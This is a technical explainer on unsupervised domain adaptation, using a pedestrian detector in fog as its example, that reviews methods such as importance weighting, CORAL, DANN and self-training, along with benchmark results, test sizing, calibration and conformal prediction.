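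Hardly any useful pairs of domains overlap in raw pixels, since no foggy image matches a clear one. Adaptation can still succeed if the domains overlap in some set of features that also predicts the label. Johansson and colleagues give the example of black-and-white digits as the source and digits printed over colour photographs as the target. Earlier researchers had raised accuracy on this task from above 55% to above 80% with unlabelled target images, and to above 95% with labelled ones. To create overlap, the features have to discard some information, such as the background. Discarding the wrong information increases the target error, and the bound from Johansson and colleagues includes an unobservable term for this loss.

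### Success, failure and cases the data leave open

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, proved that when the source error and the distance between the features are both close to zero, the target error is close to the mismatch between the two labelling rules, measured on those features. They illustrate this with three artificial problems in which a method reduces two-dimensional inputs to one feature:

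- **Success.** The same rule holds in both domains, and the feature that aligns them preserves it. The target error is zero.
- **Failure.** The inputs are the same as before, but the target's labels are reversed. The method learns exactly the same function, and it is always wrong.
- **Undetermined.** Two features achieve the same training objective. One gives a low target error and the other a high one, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

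The undetermined case can arise even when the right answer for each input never changes. An example from Johansson and colleagues can be adapted to street scenes. Suppose that in every daytime image, people are darker than the background and other objects are brighter, and that at night headlights reverse this pattern. A detector could identify people perfectly by day using either their outline or their darkness. Suppose also that half the objects in each domain are people. Each feature is then equally common by day and by night, so both are perfectly aligned. At night, the detector that relies on outlines is always right and the one that relies on darkness is always wrong, but unlabelled night images are not enough to determine which one to use.

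### What the theory is good for

Designers can still use the bounds as a list of things to control. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still treats the 2010 bound as the cleanest starting point, but warns that alignment cannot help if no single classifier performs well on both domains. A team can therefore check whether the labelling rules have changed before it starts work on alignment.

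Ben-David and colleagues also found that the bound can guide choices even when its value is too large to be informative. They trained classifiers to recognise favourable reviews of clothing, using labelled reviews of other products and some of clothing. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, but source products further from clothing by this measure still gave higher errors. When the researchers varied the weight of the clothing reviews, the bound had much the same shape as the measured error, and the weight that minimised the bound gave a low error each time. They assumed that λ was negligible, which is reasonable for reviews because "excellent" is praise for a coat or a novel, but would need evidence for people in fog.

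Unlabelled data can also provably help. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* describes settings where cheap unlabelled target examples make up most of the data a method needs. In other settings, the number of examples required grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions.

Worst-case results may also be too pessimistic. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) instead averages over the problems a learner might face and measures how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has seen the data. Suppose two labelling rules fit everything a team has seen but give different labels to every fog image, and experience in other cities makes one rule 90% likely to be correct. Choosing the likelier rule gives an expected error of 10%, although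 the worst case is 100%. This estimate depends on experience that a team entering its first foggy city doesn't have.

### Would unlabelled fog images help the detector?

Unlabelled fog images would help if some feature, such as a person's outline after contrast correction, survives in fog and relates to the label as it does in daylight. The adaptation method would also have to match people in fog with people in daylight. It could instead match their faded outlines with empty road, the same kind of mismatch as in the interval example.

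A small set of labelled fog images can test this. The images should come from separate, randomly chosen scenes. Because annotators may miss the same faint figures as the detector, the team also needs another way of knowing where people were, such as lidar or volunteers walking a planned route.

| What could go wrong | What the labelled images would show |
|---|---|
| The camera did not record enough | People cannot find the pedestrians either |
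| The city has a different labelling rule | Errors concentrate on one type of case, such as scooter riders |
| Foggy streets are emptier than sunny ones | The adapted detector gives more false alarms |
| The method matched people with empty road | The adapted detector misses most people |

Testing the adapted detector on 20 labelled pedestrians is enough to expose a gross failure, but it can't reliably distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 20% one. If the detector missed half of all pedestrians in fog, it would have only a 0.6% chance of missing four or fewer of the 20. However, it would have a 68% chance of missing two or fewer if its true miss rate were 10%, and still a 21% chance if the rate were 20%.

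With a few hundred labels, the team can also test whether the problem is in the features or the classifier. It keeps the adapted features fixed, fits a new classifier to them using some of the fog labels, and tests it on the rest. If the new classifier works, the features still contain the necessary information and the old classifier was using them incorrectly. Johansson and colleagues found this in their digit experiments, where classifiers refitted on target labels did almost as well as models trained fully on the target. If the new classifier also fails, the features may have lost that information, or the images may never have contained it.

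The same labels can then improve the detector. Ben-David and colleagues propose minimising α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error, with a larger α when there are more target labels or the domains are further apart. For values close to those in their review experiments, the bound is lowest when the source data are ignored once there are about 3,130 target labels, however much source data is available. With fewer target labels, the source data can still help. If several adapted versions look equally good on unlabelled data, the team can fine-tune each on part of the labelled set and compare them on the rest. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) develops a theory of this approach.

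## Adapting a model to new conditions with few or no labels

Adaptation improves many models, but adapting a detector with unlabelled video from the target city can't guarantee that it will work there. Developers can reweight source examples, match the statistics of source and target features, make those features hard to tell apart, or train the model on its own predictions. Each method has to beat source-only training, which uses the labelled source data without adaptation, and this has become harder as pre-trained models have improved.

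### Importance weighting

The weights w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x), used earlier to estimate an error, can also change what a model learns. Training then minimises the weighted loss

L̂_w(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Suppose the detector's team trains on 10,000 images with one pedestrian each, 9,500 taken on clear days and 500 in darkness or fog. With the earlier weights of 0.63 for day and 8 for darkness or fog, the daytime images count as 6,000 and the dark or foggy ones as 4,000.

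The cost is a noisier average, because 500 images now supply 40% of the total. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 10,000² / (9,500 × 0.63² + 500 × 8²) ≈ 2,800

By this measure, the weighted average is about as reliable as a plain average over 2,800 images from the city. The measure overstates its reliability here because the heavily weighted images also have most of the errors. With miss rates of 2% and 20%, the estimate of 9.2% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, about the same as a plain average over only 1,600 city images. Developers often cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but moves the mix of images back towards the source.

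If the team doesn't know how common each condition is, it can get the weights from a domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target images. When the classifier gives an image a probability c of coming from the target, the image's weight is c / (1 − c), so a probability of 0.89 gives a weight of about 8.

Weighting helps most when the model is too simple to fit every condition. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested it on simulated covariate shift. A linear classifier trained on the source classified 80% of target examples correctly, and the best weighting method raised this to 89%, close to the 91% it reached with target labels. A more flexible classifier reached 88% without weights and gained at most one percentage point from them. A straight boundary has to be less accurate in some regions, and the weights determine which, but a curved boundary may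 fit both domains. Weighting may therefore do little for a large neural network.

On real data, most weighting methods gave about the same accuracy as source-only training. Lalou and colleagues suggest that the domains overlapped too little and that tuning then favoured nearly equal weights. One method, which models each domain as a bell curve, cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 54% to 11%.

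### Matching feature statistics with CORAL

Correlation alignment (CORAL) gives the source features the same spread and correlations as the target features. It then trains a classifier on the converted source features with their original labels. If C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the two domains, and the features have an average of zero, the conversion is

x′ = C_T^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2) x

The factor on the right removes the source's correlations, and the one on the left adds the target's. With a single feature, this means dividing by the source's standard deviation and multiplying by the target's.

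Suppose one feature measures how strongly an outline stands out from the road, and its standard deviation is 40 by day and 15 in fog. CORAL multiplies the daytime values by 15/40. If the boundary between "person" and "no person" was 32 by day, it becomes 12, and the detector can now find a person in fog whose value is 20. Deep CORAL builds the same idea into a network by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the two covariance matrices.

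Like other alignment methods, CORAL can make a model less accurate when class proportions differ between the training data and the new data. Lalou and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 85% to 70% in simulated data where only those proportions changed.

### Adversarial alignment with DANN

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) can match more complicated differences than a covariance matrix describes. It has a feature extractor F, a label classifier G and a domain classifier D, and training solves

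min over F, G of max over D of L_label(G∘F) − λ L_domain(D∘F)

In each training step:

1. Labelled source images pass through F and G, and training adjusts both to lower the label loss.
2. Images from both domains pass through F and D, and training adjusts D to tell the domains apart.
3. Training adjusts F in the opposite direction, to raise D's loss.

If this succeeds, D does no better than chance, while G still labels source images correctly. λ controls the strength of the alignment. If it is too low, the domains stay misaligned, and if it is too high, F may discard information that G needs.

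In Lalou and colleagues' tests, DANN raised accuracy on digits from 85% to 90% but lowered it on brain signals from 54% to 41%. Choosing its settings with target labels raised accuracy on brain signals only to 42%, so poor tuning does not explain the failure.

### Self-training with a slow teacher

Self-training uses a model's own predictions on target images as labels, called pseudo-labels. In the simplest version, a source-trained model labels the target images once, and developers train a new model on both the source and target images. Any mistakes in the pseudo-labels remain throughout training.

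Newer methods revise the pseudo-labels as training proceeds. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, describe the steps for segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel to a class such as road, car or person:

1. A student network trains on labelled source images, with loss L^S.
2. A teacher network slowly follows the student: θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student. Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, set α to 0.999, so one bad update to the student barely affects the teacher.
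3. The teacher gives each pixel of a target image its most probable class, and the student trains on these pseudo-labels, with loss L^T. The image's weight, q, is the share of pixels for which the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold. Englert and Dubbelman (2025), in *VFM-UDA++*, set the threshold at 0.968.
4. A program hides 70% of the image, and the student has to reproduce the teacher's labels for all of it, with loss L^M. This trains the student to use context, such as a visible pair of legs below a hidden body.
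5. A further loss, L^FD, keeps the student's features close to those of the original pre-trained model.

The total loss is

L = L^S + q λ^T L^T + q λ^M L^M + λ^FD L^FD

where each λ sets the importance of one part. If 70% of an image's pixels pass the threshold, every pseudo-label in that image counts at 0.7, including the uncertain ones.

### How much adaptation adds to a foundation model

Englert and colleagues tested this method on DINOv2, a foundation model for images. The target was Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded mostly in German cities. The sources were either synthetic images, including some from the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA5), or real images from other driving collections. The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU), a score from 0 to 100 for how well the predicted regions match the true ones.

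| Labelled source data | Source-only training | With adaptation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Synthetic: GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 |
| Synthetic: GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| Real: BDD | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| Real: BDD, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Better source data raised the adapted model's score slightly and the source-only model's score much more, which closed the gap between them. When the source data were three varied real datasets, adaptation did not improve the score. The adapted model scored 0.3 points lower, a difference too small to show that adaptation did harm. Englert, Piva and colleagues had also found only a marginal gain when they adapted a large foundation model from one real dataset to another.

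Adaptation can still give some protection against a poor choice of synthetic data, which is useful because a team can't easily tell in advance which mixture suits its target. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes in the mixture lowered the source-only model's score by 3.8 points but the adapted model's by only 0.7. With unlabelled images from four more collections, the adapted model trained on the SynScapes mixture reached 82.2, 6.3 points above source-only training.

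The researchers then added labels for 186 Cityscapes images, one sixteenth of the total.

| Source data | Source-only training, then 186 labels | Adaptation with 186 labels | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three synthetic collections | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Three real collections | 83.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

With a sixteenth of the labels, adaptation matched full supervision whether the source data were synthetic or real. But it beat fine-tuning alone on the same labels by only 2.1 points with synthetic sources and 1.2 with real ones. Englert and colleagues doubt that such gains justify the extra complexity for most driving systems. They recommend adaptation as a fallback when the target differs greatly from the labelled data and has no labels of its own. They also acknowledge that developers may find it hard to guarantee that their source data are varied enough to make adaptation unnecessary.

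Testing on Cityscapes may make source-only training look better than it would on other datasets. Schwonberg, Werner and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* that DINOv2's developers used Cityscapes to select similar images for pre-training. The model had already learned from images chosen to resemble the target. Englert and colleagues also describe Cityscapes as a fairly narrow target, so their results are limited evidence of performance in fog or at night.

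### From clear days to fog and night

Schwonberg and colleagues tested a shift much closer to the detector's. They trained on clear daytime images from ACDC, a driving dataset that also has matching scenes in bad weather and at night, and adapted to each difficult condition separately. They used an older network, MiT-B5, and a stronger one, EVA02-L, which was pre-trained on captioned images. MIC, DACS and DAFormer are all self-training methods.

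| Network | Training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiT-B5 | Source-only | 70.9 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 36.4 |
| MiT-B5 | MIC | 79.6 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EVA02-L | Source-only | 81.4 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 59.0 |
| EVA02-L | DACS | 82.6 | 75.6 | 77.7 | 57.6 |
| EVA02-L | DAFormer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 53.9 |

Adaptation raised the older network's night score by 17 points, although MIC also used higher-resolution images, which may explain some of the gain. Without adaptation, the stronger network did even better in every condition. All four adaptation methods tried on it lowered its night score, by 1.4 to 5.1 points.

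Part of this harm may be avoidable, because Schwonberg and colleagues kept each method's original settings. DAFormer includes a penalty that keeps the model's features close to those of a network pre-trained on ImageNet. On EVA02-L, which had learned different features, this penalty was five to ten times as large as on MiT-B5. Englert and Dubbelman replaced it with one that compares the student with its own foundation model and needs no labels. Their method scored 68.7 on a shift from day to night, against 60.2 for MIC, but without a source-only result, the comparison doesn't show how much adaptation contributed.

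The detector's team should therefore start with the strongest pre-trained model it can run in the car. Adaptation might then help in fog but hurt at night, so the team has to check its effect in each condition separately.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as λ, the confidence threshold or the length of training. Developers normally pick the values that work best on labelled validation data, but here the target has no labels, and the best settings for the source may be poor for the target. Researchers have proposed scores for choosing settings without target labels. Lalou and colleagues measured how closely several of these scores tracked true accuracy in the target.

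| Score | How it rates a model | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circular validation | Adapts to the target, labels it, adapts back using those labels, and counts how many source labels it recovers | 0.71 |
| Importance-weighted validation | Measures accuracy on source examples, weighted to resemble the target | 0.56 |
| MixVal | Blends target examples and checks whether predictions on the blends are consistent | 0.34 |
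| Prediction entropy | Measures how confident the model is on target examples | 0.06 or less |

Confidence is a poor guide to how well a model works, because a useless model can be very confident. If a detector gives every foggy image a 99% probability of "no person", its average entropy is 0.06. A detector that is usually right with 80% confidence has an entropy of 0.50, so choosing the model with the lowest entropy would select the useless one.

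Circular validation can fail too. In the previous section's interval example, one alignment made every target prediction wrong. Adapting back with the same alignment would reverse the mistake and recover every source label, so circular validation would give a perfect score. In Lalou and colleagues' experiments, when circular or importance-weighted validation gave scores near 1, true accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

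### Why published gains shrink

Researchers who use target labels to choose a method's settings report results that a team without such labels can't expect to match. To measure the difference, Lalou and colleagues tested 20 shallow methods, which work on fixed features, on four simulated datasets and eight real ones with a total of 51 pairs of source and target domains. They also tested seven deep methods, which retrain the network, on four of the real datasets.

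The table gives the accuracy (%) of selected shallow methods, with settings chosen without target labels. The first three datasets contain images, the next two contain text, and the two after those contain tables of attributes.

| Method | Office31 | OfficeHome | Digits | Newsgroups | Amazon reviews | Mushrooms | Phishing | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 65 | 56 | 54 | 59 | 70 | 72 | 91 | 55 |
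| KLIEP (importance weighting) | 65 | 56 | 54 | 60 | 69 | 72 | 91 | 55 |
| CORAL | 65 | 57 | 62 | 73 | 70 | 72 | 92 | 62 |
| Linear optimal transport | 66 | 57 | 64 | 82 | 70 | 76 | 91 | 61 |
| Entropic optimal transport | 64 | 58 | 60 | 83 | 62 | 75 | 86 | 54 |
| Transfer component analysis | 4 | 2 | 7 | 61 | 61 | 49 | 48 | 26 |
| Training on target labels | 89 | 80 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 97 | 64 |

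Optimal transport methods move source examples onto target examples while moving them as little as possible overall. The linear version, which applies one simple transformation to all the data, had the best average rank, followed by CORAL. Both helped on some datasets and did little harm on the others, while the more flexible entropic version lost eight points on Amazon reviews, where label proportions differ between domains. Transfer component analysis, which looks for a few combined features with similar distributions in both domains, did very badly on most datasets, even when the researchers used target labels to choose its settings.

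Deep methods can lose nearly all their gains when their settings are chosen without target labels. When target labels were used to choose the settings, Deep CORAL raised accuracy from 77% to 82% on Office31 and from 58% to 63% on OfficeHome. Without those labels, it reached only 77% and 59%. MCC, the deep method with the best average rank, kept its gains on images, reaching 83% and 66%. But on brain signals, which had few training examples, none of the seven deep methods beat source-only training.

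Even the realistic figures are slightly inflated. For each method, Lalou and colleagues used the label-free score that gave the best average accuracy on the real targets, and they needed target labels to identify it.

Weak baselines also exaggerate gains. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) switched off the adaptation in the published code for several methods. The resulting models, trained only on source data, should have been equally accurate, but they differed considerably because the programs used different classifiers, image alterations or test procedures. Many earlier experiments also tested models on the same target images they had adapted to without labels.

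Kalluri and colleagues compared adaptation methods using a common procedure and found that the methods helped less with better networks. On a shift from photographs to clip art, the best method improved accuracy by 20% relative to source-only training with ResNet-50, an older network, but by only 7% with Swin, a newer one. Source-only training with Swin reached 55.5% accuracy, higher than the 54.5% of the best published adaptation method with ResNet-50. The ranking of the methods also changed with the network, and some older, simpler methods beat recent ones.

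### When more unlabelled data stop helping

Kalluri and colleagues also varied the number of unlabelled target images from 1% to 100% of those available. In most cases, using a quarter of the images gave accuracy within about 1% of that achieved with all of them. On a shift from paintings to photographs, the improvement levelled off at 10% to 15% of the images. By contrast, using all the labelled source images instead of half raised target accuracy by up to 10%.

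Methods such as DANN probably stop improving at about a quarter of the data partly because their domain classifier does too, so further images add little information about how the domains differ. The researchers did not retune the methods for each amount of data, so better settings might improve results somewhat on large collections.

In the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, more unlabelled data reduce the upper bound on target error. Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict with this theory, but the conflict is weaker than it looks. Extra data reduce only the bound's sampling error, and the actual error need not fall when the bound does.

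Englert and colleagues found the same levelling off in segmentation. Adding more unlabelled Cityscapes images changed the score from 79.8 to 79.5 with the GTA5 source and left it at 81.5 with the best synthetic mixture. Englert and Dubbelman had reported a 2.4-point gain from enlarging the source and target data together, but these later results suggest that most of such a gain comes from the source. For the detector, a varied sample of foggy streets will therefore probably help more than hundreds of extra hours from the same few roads.

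### How self-training goes wrong

Self-training can make a confident error permanent. In an earlier example, the detector gave a person in fog a score of 0.02. That is 98% confidence in "no person", which passes the threshold of 0.968, so the student trains on the wrong label and gives the person an even lower score. The teacher's score gradually falls too. A higher threshold may only delay the problem. Masking doesn't solve it either, since the student is still trained to reproduce the teacher's mistake.

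Weighting whole images is also risky for small objects. A distant pedestrian might cover 0.1% of an image. If the teacher's confidence is low on those pixels but high on all the others, q is 0.999. The student then trains on the teacher's prediction for the pedestrian at almost full weight.

Rare classes can disappear in a similar way. Suppose cyclists make up 2% of the people in the target images, and the teacher mistakes half of them for pedestrians. Cyclists then make up 1% of the people in the pseudo-labels. A student trained on these labels will predict "cyclist" less often, and cyclists may make up 0.5% in the next round of pseudo-labels. Correct labels in the source counteract this, and Englert and Dubbelman strengthen their effect by training the student on more source images that contain uncommon classes. This helps less if cyclists in the target look different from those in the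 source.

The average score can rise even when the model loses a class entirely. With 19 classes, if IoU rose by 5 points in 18 of them and fell from 60 to 0 in the last, mIoU would still rise by 1.6 points. A team should therefore track each class's share of the pseudo-labels during training and investigate any class whose share keeps shrinking.

### Bridges, where damage labels hardly exist

Engineers who monitor bridges and buildings have little choice but to work without target labels, because serious damage is rare and nobody can damage a bridge in use to collect examples. Sensors record how a structure vibrates, and a model detects signs of damage in the recordings. Temperature, wind and traffic also change the vibrations, so a useful model has to respond to damage but not to these effects. Zhang and Liang reviewed 68 studies that adapt knowledge from simulations, laboratory structures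 or other bridges to new measurements.

Alignment can remove the evidence of damage along with the harmless differences between structures. Suppose a healthy source bridge vibrates at 2.00 cycles per second and a damaged target bridge at 1.90. The target's greater length accounts for 0.06 of the difference, and damage accounts for 0.04. Matching the two averages removes the whole difference, so the damaged bridge looks healthy. Engineers could instead base the alignment only on measurements taken when the target was known to be sound, but Zhang and Liang note that many existing structures have no such record.

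They warn that adversarial methods in particular can hide subtle damage if they force the domains too close together, and recommend limiting the alignment and stopping training early. Studies in this field have used statistical methods such as CORAL more often than adversarial ones, and Zhang and Liang attribute this to statistical methods being easier to interpret. Methods that improve their pseudo-labels in rounds can spread early mistakes, which are more likely when there are few examples of damage.

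### When to label a few hundred examples instead

Developers of a pedestrian detector can usually collect labels, and results on Cityscapes suggest that they should. For a model trained on the best synthetic mixture, fine-tuning on 186 labelled images raised mIoU by 3.3 points, while adaptation without labels raised it by 1.8. For a model trained on varied real sources, the labelled images added 0.5 points and adaptation added nothing. Using both gave the highest score in each case, so adaptation is worth trying after collecting labels.

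A small labelled set can also make a model too specialised. Englert and colleagues tested their models on WildDash2, a varied driving collection not used in training. For the model trained on real sources, fine-tuning on the 186 Cityscapes images lowered the WildDash2 score from 73.9 to 71.7. The score was 73.8 when they combined adaptation with the same labels. A team that labels images from only one foggy district should therefore check that the detector still works elsewhere.

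Labelling data from the new conditions should come first if the labelling rules or class proportions may have changed, if errors on a rare class could injure someone, or if training on the source data alone already works fairly well. Adaptation without labels makes more sense when the source data are synthetic or narrow, when a car can run only a small network, or when labels can't be obtained, as is the case for most bridges.

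If the detector's team labels 300 pedestrians in fog and sets aside half of them to compare the source-only, fine-tuned and adapted versions, a measured miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The team could then reject a version that misses 40%, but couldn't tell which of two versions is better if they miss 18% and 20%. If the adapted version isn't clearly better, the team should keep the simpler one.

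## Testing the result and judging the evidence

A few hundred labels can be enough to reject a bad version of the pedestrian detector. Showing that the chosen version is safe enough to use requires a separate test with more cases and stricter rules about where they come from.

### Holding out whole places and periods

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) points out that developers usually test a model on examples drawn at random from the same pool as its training data. Such a test can fail to reveal a large drop in accuracy on other data, as De Candido (2023) shows in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*. He trained models on one of two public datasets to predict when a car on a motorway would change lanes. Statistical tests found no shift between random parts of the same dataset, but accuracy fell by up to 70% when the models were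 tested on the other dataset.

Developers should therefore hold out whatever will be new in use. For a diagnostic model that will move to other hospitals, this means whole hospitals. For the detector, it means whole districts of the target city and a later winter. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the data by site and period before making any altered copies, and keep all images of one patient or one street scene together.
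2. Use one part for training, a second for choosing settings and a third for the final test. The final test set contains only real recordings.
3. Keep the final test set away from adaptation too. A method that aligns features or makes pseudo-labels can adjust to the test images without their labels, so the unlabelled video should come from other districts and weeks.
4. Write down the largest acceptable error for each condition before looking at any results.
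5. Run the test once, and report each condition separately with a confidence interval.

A confidence interval calculated from one hospital's patients accounts only for chance differences among those patients. Suppose a team holds out five hospitals in turn and measures miss rates of 4%, 5%, 5%, 7% and 19%. Even if each figure is based on thousands of patients, the team has tested only five hospitals, and the 8% average is a poor prediction of the miss rate at a sixth.

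Pre-trained weights can also leak information about the test domain, a risk that *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) examines. A team that starts from a foundation model should therefore record its own test images after that model's release.

The test labels need checking as well. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test for language models, and found that 16 had a wrong or unphysical reference answer. In foggy images, the more likely error is the one described earlier, where both the annotators and the detector miss a faint figure.

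### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the detector finds every pedestrian in n independent encounters. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 encounters in fog without a miss, the team can claim a miss rate of at most 1%. After 3,000 without a miss, it can claim at most 0.1%, but each miss raises the limit.

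| Misses observed | Upper limit | With 300 encounters | With 3,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6% | 0.26% |

A good detector can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss. The team should plan a larger test that allows a few misses. Testing rare conditions requires much more data. Only one pedestrian in 20 appears on a foggy night, so finding 300 of them would mean randomly sampling about 6,000 pedestrians.

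Comparing two versions takes fewer cases if both run on the same encounters, because only the cases where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose a new version finds 15 people whom the old one missed and misses 5 whom the old one found. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

Safety standards set targets far stricter than tests of this size can verify. Lohn gives approximate tolerable failure rates for car functions, from one per million hours to one per 100 million hours for the most critical. Demonstrating the strictest rate by driving alone would take 300 million hours without a failure. He also calculates that a classifier handling ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to fail only once in 1,000 hours. These targets apply to complete functions, and engineers can meet them with less reliable parts if the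 parts fail independently.

### Why copies and video frames are not extra cases

Suppose the team photographs 30 people in fog and makes ten altered copies of each picture. If the detector finds the person in all 300 copies, the rule above seems to give a limit of 1%. But if the detector always finds a person in either all ten copies or none, the team has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the limit is about 10%.

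Most groups of related images lie between these extremes. If the team has n images in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the number of independent cases is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 images in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 55 cases. Successive video frames have the same problem, since a person visible for three seconds at ten frames a second appears in 30 nearly identical images. The team should count encounters instead, and record a miss if the detector hasn't found the person by the time the car must start braking. Encounters on one evening also share fog, so a thousand of them can still be a small test.

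In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) built sets of small photographs from a few originals and many altered copies. The models' accuracy on shifted data varied much more when the near-copies were in the test set than when they were in the training set.

Researchers can account for grouped data by resampling whole groups when they calculate a confidence interval. This fails when there are no misses, because every resample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. They then have to go back to the 3/n rule, with n as the number of independent groups.

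Near-copies of test images in the training set can make a detector's measured miss rate lower than its miss rate on new scenes. Suppose 40% of the foggy test images have a near-copy in the training set, and the detector misses 2% of the people in those images and 20% in the rest. The measured miss rate would be 12.8%, although the rate for new scenes is 20%.

### What synthetic tests can show

Simulated tests are good at finding failures. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) tested a network that moved a simulated robot towards a goal while an obstacle crossed its path. In 100,000 scenarios, the robot succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly by not reaching its goal in 4.18%, and failed harmfully by hitting the obstacle in 5.47%. The harmless failures occurred only with slow obstacles, because the network had learned to wait for the obstacle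 to pass and ran out of time. The collisions occurred only when the goal was more than about 38 inches away.

A simulator can also isolate one factor. The detector's team could render the same street with visibility falling from 500 to 50 metres and record the visibility at which the detector stops detecting the person. Real recordings rarely allow this, because light, traffic and clothing change along with the fog.

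The 5.47% collision rate applies to a test in which every speed and distance was equally likely. To predict the rate under other conditions, O'Brien and colleagues divided the scenarios into 1,000 regions and weighted the result in each region by how often its scenarios would occur in use, the same calculation that gave the detector's 9.2% miss rate in the city. Weather records can supply the probabilities, so a team with test results from Palo Alto could estimate performance in Seattle before driving there. The predictions were accurate in simulation, but the method assumes that the listed variables determine the outcome and that every region contains at least one test. Images don't meet the first condition, because two pictures of a person 50 metres away in equal fog can differ in many other ways. O'Brien and colleagues left images for later work.

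A simulated test therefore cannot establish how often the detector will miss real people. The weights have to come from the city, and the failure rates depend on how closely the simulated fog resembles real fog. The team can check the resemblance by rendering copies of some real foggy scenes and comparing the detector's results on each scene and its copy.

### Calibration and prediction sets

A car that slows down when the detector is unsure depends on the detector's scores as well as its final answers. Scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 80% of images with a score of 0.8 contain a person. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's raw output z by a constant T before converting it to a score. Developers choose T using labelled data held out from training.

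In an earlier example, a person in fog had z = −4 and a score of 0.02, so the car drove on. With T = 2, the score rises to 0.12 and the car slows down. But if the scores were already accurate on clear days, a T fitted to clear days will be close to 1 and barely change the scores. T also divides every image's z by the same number, so it can't separate this person from an empty road with the same z. The National Academies therefore call for calibration to the distribution the system meets in use.

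Prediction sets replace the single answer with a list that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99%. Developers can build them using conformal prediction. They score 999 labelled examples by how little probability the model gave to each true label, and use the 990th smallest score as a threshold. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the detector's set contains both "person" and "no person", the car should slow down.

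The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model is. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and 990 of those places are within the threshold.

Under a shift, the places are no longer equally likely. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 99.5% of pedestrians on clear days and 90% in darkness or fog. With the training mix, the average is the guaranteed 99%. With the city's mix, it is 0.6 × 99.5% + 0.4 × 90% = 95.7%, so the sets omit the right answer about four times as often as the guarantee allows. In darkness or fog alone, they omit it ten times as often as the guarantee allows, both before and after the mix changes.

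The team can restore the guarantee by choosing a separate threshold for each condition, but a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 labelled examples from each one. With only 20 from foggy nights, the method has to put both labels in every set for that condition, and the car would slow down for every foggy-night image.

### When accuracy on familiar data is a guide

Testing in new conditions would matter less if the best model on familiar data were reliably the best elsewhere. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. They converted each accuracy with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the two converted accuracies then lay almost on a straight line when plotted against each other. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted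 accuracy that the line explains.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained networks | New camera sites | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 |

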